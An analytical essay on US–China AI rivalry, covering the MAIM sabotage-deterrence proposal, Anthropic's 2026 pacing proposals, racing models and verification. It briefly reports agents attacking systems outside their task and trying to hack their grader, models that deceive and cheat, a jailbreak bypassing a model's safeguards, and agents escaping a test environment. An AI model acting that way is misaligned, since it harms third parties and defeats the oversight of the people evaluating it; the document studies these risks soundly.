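*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the nuclear risks that countries take with AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say that a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient, much as the Cold War powers stabilised their rivalry by protecting their nuclear forces.

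China has already reacted to fears of this kind. Zhang attributes China's nuclear build-up above all to concern that American missile defences and precision weapons could defeat a small arsenal, and dates the main decisions to 2015 and 2016, years before the current AI race. Some American officials instead see it as a bid for parity or a way to coerce China's neighbours. But even 1,500 warheads, the highest recent projection for 2035, would be less than half the current American stockpile.

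Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders calmer because they would worry less about losing it. But if Chinese leaders believed that AI would soon make any arsenal vulnerable, they might try to stop American AI projects instead of building more missiles.

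## The MAIM proposal: sabotaging a rival before it pulls ahead

A country that fears a rival's AI project can try to sabotage it before it is finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such sabotage could stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was the Scale AI chief behind the "AI War" advertisement.

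They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state attacks as soon as a rival's project seems to threaten its survival, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them.

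The three authors are inconsistent about whether MAIM exists yet. They write in the paper's abstract that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but in the paper's Q&A they write that it "may soon exist". In the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they only "expect" it to become the default.

### From spying to missiles

The paper sets out a series of escalating responses that starts with espionage. If spies find a threatening project, the next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with a model or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, then physical strikes on the data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

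Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes some of the steps China could take. It could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. At the most extreme, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, whose pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. Delaney thinks the most extreme steps are by far the least likely.

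Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack, and would build data centres far from cities so that a strike killed fewer people. They would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing for a breakout. Eventually, inspectors aided by AI would check what the data centres were doing. Both countries would continue to develop AI, but each would be able to stop the other from making a sudden dash for superintelligence.

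### Why a weakening state may fight early

The reasoning behind MAIM predates the AI race. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is costly, so two rational states should usually be able to find a settlement both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that the balance of power is shifting. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well later, but once it is stronger it will have little reason to keep the promise. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, rapid shift can cause a war even if both sides fully know each other's strength and aims.

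Suppose the United States and China dispute something worth 100 points, and each would lose 20 points by fighting a war. A peaceful settlement gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning a war. China's chance of winning is 50 per cent now but will fall to 10 per cent if the United States pulls ahead. Fighting now is worth 30 points to China (50 − 20), while waiting would bring a settlement worth 10, so China fights.

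A war now is also worth 30 points to the United States, so both countries would be better off with a deal that gives China between 30 and 70. The United States might sincerely promise China 40. But after it pulled ahead, it could reopen the deal, and China would have to accept 10.

In general, a state in this position fights if its odds are about to fall by more than the war would cost. Changing one assumption at a time shows how sensitive the decision is:

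| Assumption | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| China's odds will fall to 10% | 30 | 10 |
| China's odds will fall only to 40% | 30 | 40 |
| Fighting also brings a 5% risk of a nuclear war that costs China 1,000 | −20 | 10 |
| There is only a 12.5% chance that the odds will fall to 10% | 30 | 45 |

In the third case, a nuclear risk of just 2 per cent makes waiting as good as fighting. The last case reflects Patell and Guest's point that China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy China's independence. If China gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. In this example, China should attack only if it considers its decline more likely than not.

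Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) adds that states facing a closing window attack sooner, take larger risks and leave less time for diplomacy. In the 1940s the leading country talked of striking before its window closed, but in the AI race the follower has more to fear from waiting.

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making US promises believable. The gains from dominating China might be so large that no penalty for breaking a promise would outweigh them, and a president who meant the promise might be followed by one who did not. One idea is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that rule. Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit on itself. But if China expected to catch up within a few years, the promise would only have to hold until then.

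### Seeing inside a rival's laboratory

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Analysts can count data centres in satellite images, and spies can track chip purchases, but neither method would reveal a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, often at several sites, and that their security is poor, so China probably has an easier time monitoring its rival. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though their open-weight releases reveal something about their progress.

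A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too. This gives the rival good reason to hide more or to spread false information about how far it has got.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real threats were rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to dominance, and that analysts recognise the danger 90 per cent of the time when it is real and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when it is not. An alarm would then be correct only 32 per cent of the time. That is below the 50 per cent at which China should attack in the earlier example, but a government that feared subjugation might not wait for better odds.

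A false alarm nearly led the US to use force in 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, according to CNN. The case had nothing to do with MAIM, but a ship's cargo is far easier to check than the abilities of an unreleased model.

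Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a government that has prepared its sabotage and announced when it will use it can act on a false alarm faster than one that has done neither.

### Where to draw the line

The clearest trigger that MAIM's defenders propose is an "intelligence recursion", a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that this is almost the last moment to act. MIRI is a research institute whose co-founder has called for an international halt to frontier AI, backed by air strikes if necessary. Abecassis wants a deterrent like MAIM with an earlier trigger, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Countries could monitor these more easily,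 but would have to give up some of AI's benefits.

Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a developer automates its research a little at a time and never takes a step large enough to justify an attack. Events in 2026 fit this description. In September Amodei reported a drastic acceleration that public test scores had not shown. If Americans with the same published data could not agree on how far self-improvement had gone, Chinese intelligence officers would have struggled to tell when it crossed a line.

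Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no country has tested the threshold. The example illustrates how ambiguity can be useful, but it is awkward for MAIM because the same threat might deter China from attacking American data centres.

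The two sides also disagree about timing. Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion might reach a decisive capability before a rival could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja write that it would take months or years under most projections, long enough for sabotage. Delaney adds that a very slow takeoff would remove the need for sabotage, because China could keep up. MAIM therefore matters most if takeoff lasts between a few months and a few years.

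### Whether the threat would make anyone stop

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published a critique of MAIM. They argue, among other things, that the threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to halt its AI project. The country loses the project if it halts, and loses no more than that if a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

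This argument is convincing against a demand to give up advanced AI altogether. It is weaker against a demand to avoid only fully automated research, because a country that complied would keep its data centres, its current models and their revenue, all of which a strike might destroy. A country therefore has more reason to comply with the narrower demand, but a rival would find compliance much harder to monitor from outside.

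Hendrycks and Khoja claim that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would slow its research. If it also refused inspections and ignored several rounds of minor sabotage, other states would know what it intended.

### How much an attack could delay

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats RAND's judgement that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that a developer could rebuild what it lost, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. They add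 that protecting these centres would take a lot of time and effort, making a developer less competitive.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that physically damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, gives some idea of how much damage sabotage might do. According to Abecassis, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. The growth rates used earlier for chips and algorithms, which together multiply a developer's effective computing power by 18 each year, give a rough estimate of what a similar loss would mean in AI.

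| Share of chips destroyed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 11% | Two weeks |
| 50% | 3 months |
| 76% | 6 months |
| 81% | 7 months |

To erase a seven-month American lead by destroying chips, China would have to destroy about four-fifths of the leader's and lose none of its own. Even that might not be enough, because American companies could move their remaining chips from serving customers to training. An attack that also cut off new chips from Taiwan would cause a longer delay.

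If a sabotaged country retaliated in kind, the gap between the two rivals would stay roughly the same. Abecassis has seen this happen in tabletop exercises, where players acting for the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue at a slower pace. He has not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped development. Russia would be harder to restrain this way, since it has no leading AI project for others to sabotage.

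For the country that is behind, theft may work better than destruction. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft requires no physical destruction, and American companies' weak security makes it feasible. But it speeds up the follower instead of slowing the leader, so it would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI, which is another concern behind MAIM.

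### The risk of nuclear war

If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker may have to threaten something worse. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from denial (making the project fail) towards punishment (hurting the country in other ways). Punishment is generally more dangerous because it gives the victim more to avenge.

Sabotage could risk nuclear escalation even if it stopped well short of missile strikes. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Firing a long-range missile at a data centre would be more dangerous still, because American officers might not know whether it carried a nuclear warhead until it landed.

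Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Better security would normally be good for a country that is ahead, but under MAIM it would remove its rivals' milder options.

Delaney still thinks a determined China could make the United States back down. American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, and Beijing could offer to slow its own AI work in return. But China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences, and an American president might not want to look weak.

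Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, Delaney sees a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will give way. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and small changes to them matter. The result would be 51 per cent if each step had an 80 per cent chance, and 12.5 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance. Even so, Delaney is far from claiming that MAIM already operates.

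### Exposed or protected data centres

Much of the debate in 2026 was about whether countries should leave their AI projects open to attack. Early in the year, Mazarr argued that they should not. Under his proposal, the United States would promise not to attack Chinese AI projects but would watch them closely. It would also keep investing in its own projects and hide, disperse and defend its data centres. He compares this to the nuclear balance of the Cold War, which in his view rested on each side's confidence that it would survive a first strike. He argues that MAIM would instead create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

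In April, Frelinger and Mueller also proposed a strategy that puts resilience first. It does not depend on winning or slowing the race, and it includes ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

Mazarr's case depends on gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that neither country faces a single moment of total defeat. He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts did not see such a moment approaching. That is evidence against the claim that MAIM already deters anyone, since China cannot be threatening to prevent something it does not expect.

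However, Chinese opinion could change quickly, possibly in response to a threat from an American company rather than from Washington. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If an American company automated its research and began to pull ahead, Beijing might mistake its work for a government project. Well-protected data centres would then make an attack less likely to succeed, but they could also convince China that the United States was preparing to take a permanent lead.

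## Anthropic's proposals of 2026: lengthen the lead, then slow down

MAIM would restrain the leading country by making it fear an attack. In 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leader restrain itself once its lead was long enough to allow it. The paper *2028*, published in May, describes how the United States could lengthen its lead over China. In two essays, from September and November, Dario Amodei asks American companies to slow down and use the time to make AI safer.

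### How the lead would grow

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese developers' access to American chips in foreign data centres, tightened the rules on chipmaking machines and deterred distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match that year's releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

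Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China. By the formula used earlier for compute gaps, that would give a lead of only ten months. A 12-month lead from compute alone would require an 18-fold gap, and a 24-month lead a 324-fold gap. The rest of the lead would have to come from keeping American methods and model outputs away from Chinese developers.

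### Why slowing down requires a lead

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that he saw progress accelerating as AI began to help build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

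He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and their companies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

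The current American lead is less than a year, so if the United States slowed down by a year or two and China did not, China would overtake it. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly enough to prevent this. An agreement with China would make the length of the lead matter less, but Anthropic thinks talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It also argues that a close race discourages companies from taking precautions and governments from requiring them.

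### What Anthropic has done and what it wants from the law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require frontier companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to improve future ones.

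Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

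Other steps divert the company's staff and reduce its sales. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Some of the extra effort goes into protecting model weights from theft, which also protects the American lead.

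### What the delays cost

The simplest estimate assumes that all progress stops during each wait. The table gives the total delay in months.

| Wait after each new model | One generation | Three generations | Six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 90 days | 3.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 |

On this estimate, a 60-day wait per generation would use up a seven-month lead by the fourth generation, and a 90-day wait by the third. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up 2.8 months over six generations, or 31 to 40 per cent of a seven-to-nine-month lead. The six-week pretraining delay would happen only once and use up 1.4 months.

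These figures are too high because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waits to the AI Futures Project's model of accelerating progress. Waits of 60 days delayed superintelligence by about four months, and waits of 14 days delayed it by 37 days. In both cases, the total delay was only as long as two or three complete stops of the same length as each wait.

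*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) applied the same group's model to earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delayed the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Both analyses depend on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement only weakly confirms the results.

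Lifland calculates that the six-week pretraining delay set AI progress back by only two or three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use better methods. He thinks his estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay can lose a company six weeks of sales to a competitor without making dangerous AI arrive much later. The delay also reduces the United States' lead over China only slightly if OpenAI and Google carry on.

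If a 60-day rule applied to every American company and China did not slow down, the resulting four-month delay would reduce a lead of seven to nine months to between three and five. The lead Anthropic hopes for would shrink to 8 to 20 months. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers who copy American models would have less to copy. But a 60-day wait would not provide Amodei's extra year. At the rate Gould and Bostock found, a year's delay would require waiting nearly six months after every model, and it would more than erase the current lead.

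The United States appears able to slow down briefly without losing its lead. Abu Baker (2026) argues in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that it could do so for a month, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to cooperate. According to a reply to that post, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index on 23 October, exactly six months after an American model first exceeded that score.

Critics who want a much longer slowdown find these measures inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could build, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He would pause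 American AI research now to show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the link between a lead and safety in an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

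The teams also differ in how much they dislike losing, which is measured by their enmity, *e*. If a team's own safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *d*, measured in the same units as safety. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It could instead win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. It will do so if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the highest level of safety at which the leader can still win is

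*s* = *d* / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. A longer lead allows more safety, and more enmity allows less. If full safety would take 24 months of extra work, the chance of avoiding disaster is:

| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 58% | 29% |
| 12 months | 100% | 50% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% |

This supports Anthropic's argument that a longer lead allows the leader to be more cautious. But it also implies that if the campaign to lengthen the lead from seven to 12 months doubled the enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 58 to 50 per cent.

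The model assumes that the race has one winner and that safety only slows a team down, but AI development may have no single winner, and customers may prefer a safer product. Amodei counts on that preference, and on researchers wanting to work for responsible companies, to start what he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so pushes its competitors to go faster as well as to be safer.

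### Whether seeking a lead defeats its purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing, is also a reason not to race. It would give a rival a motive to attack, which MAIM relies on. The leader would also be hurrying to build a system powerful enough to escape its control, and a government that kept control of the system could evade democratic limits at home. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to.

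Anthropic does not propose to subdue China, and the good scenario it describes includes safety talks. But China has little reason to treat a two-year American lead as harmless, especially if American AI is improving itself. Patell and Guest's warning about preventive war applies even if Washington's intentions are peaceful.

Anthropic replies that a large lead would give the United States leverage to make Beijing cooperate. The nuclear precedent offers little support for this. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. This is only one case, but a country that is far behind may prefer to catch up rather than sign an agreement that keeps it behind.

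Anthropic also mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be harmful. It does have good evidence that the Communist Party uses AI for repression, including facial recognition and the mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

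This evidence supports concern about repression and weak safeguards, but it does not show what China could force other countries to do if it were some months ahead. In Anthropic's bad scenario, China is still slightly behind and gains its advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. A longer American lead in models would not necessarily prevent that. Anthropic could fairly answer that governments have to prepare for dangers before anyone can demonstrate them, but by the same reasoning they also have to prepare for the danger of provoking China.

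### Whether Anthropic gains from its own advice

Restrictions on Chinese developers would weaken Anthropic's competitors, and a slowdown could preserve its position at home. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), calls it "pretty convenient" for a company earning billions to want its competitors to pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community at the time.

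Some of Amodei's proposals go against the company's interests. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and thinks companies that obey the new rules should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Moving skilled researchers away from improving models is also expensive. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the pretraining delay is a real sacrifice. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

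A company could also make a larger sacrifice without giving up the race. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if the others do not follow. A company with a lead of seven to nine months could try this for a month or two and still be ahead. It would be hard to tell whether competitors had really followed, because the evidence would be ambiguous, and the company would be losing ground while it waited.

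### The case for full speed

Within hours of Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the call to slow down, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

One argument for full speed is that if a year's slowdown delayed medical cures by a year, many people would die who might have lived. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is weaker for the short delays Amodei proposes, and it depends on full speed not leading to disaster.

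Another argument is that the industry might be unable to restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) attributes much of AI's recent progress to rapidly growing investment and expects a pause to scare investors away for years. The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors can tolerate a six-week delay, but it does not show how they would react to an industry-wide halt.

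Competition with China is the most influential argument in Washington against slowing down. A country that slows down alone is certain to lose part of its lead, and nobody can measure how much safety it gains in return. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose: the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the Chip Security Act on tracking chips, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of AI chips to China.

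### What the two governments agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. China's kept the term "AI", while the White House's used "super intelligence". CBS News reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

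The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It could be valuable if an American company's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Chinese networks, because Beijing might otherwise take the accident for an act of war. Amodei welcomed the channel, but it does not limit what either country may build, and each government could still lie about an incident.

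When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for China and the US to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

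BIS's rule against renting large numbers of American chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new chip restrictions would test the détente. Amodei wants Washington to tighten controls and negotiate at the same time. Shenzhen, an early trial of that combination, produced friendly words about safety but no limit on AI development.

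### How to verify a slower pace

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Missile inspectors could count launchers and watch factory gates, but AI inspectors would have to find out what chips were computing, which they cannot see from outside.

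A waiting period is especially hard to check, because a company could break it by letting a few researchers use the new model. To address this, Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies, modelled on the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That could work within one country, but an inspector from a rival country with an employee's access could also take home the methods that the export controls are meant to keep from that country.

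Limits on computing power are easier to verify. Lifland favours a cap on the amount that companies may use for AI research. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the declared training to see whether the records matched. If 10 per cent of a country's declared chips were being used to break the rules, checking 44 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 1 per cent were, inspectors would need to check 459 for the same chance.

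Sampling cannot find chips that a country never declared. The 33,000 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 operations would draw roughly 50 megawatts. Satellites could spot a data centre of that size, but it might look like any other. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, 5,500 chips could achieve the same result a year later, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each year.

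The time inspectors have to catch Chinese cheating depends on the size of the American lead. If both countries agreed to stop and China secretly carried on at its normal pace, it would erase a seven-month lead in seven months, so inspectors would have to find the violation and Washington would have to respond before then. An 18-month lead would give them more than twice as long. China would have no such margin, because any American cheating would put it further behind from the first day. The longer the American lead, the stronger the proof of American compliance China would need before it could safely agree.
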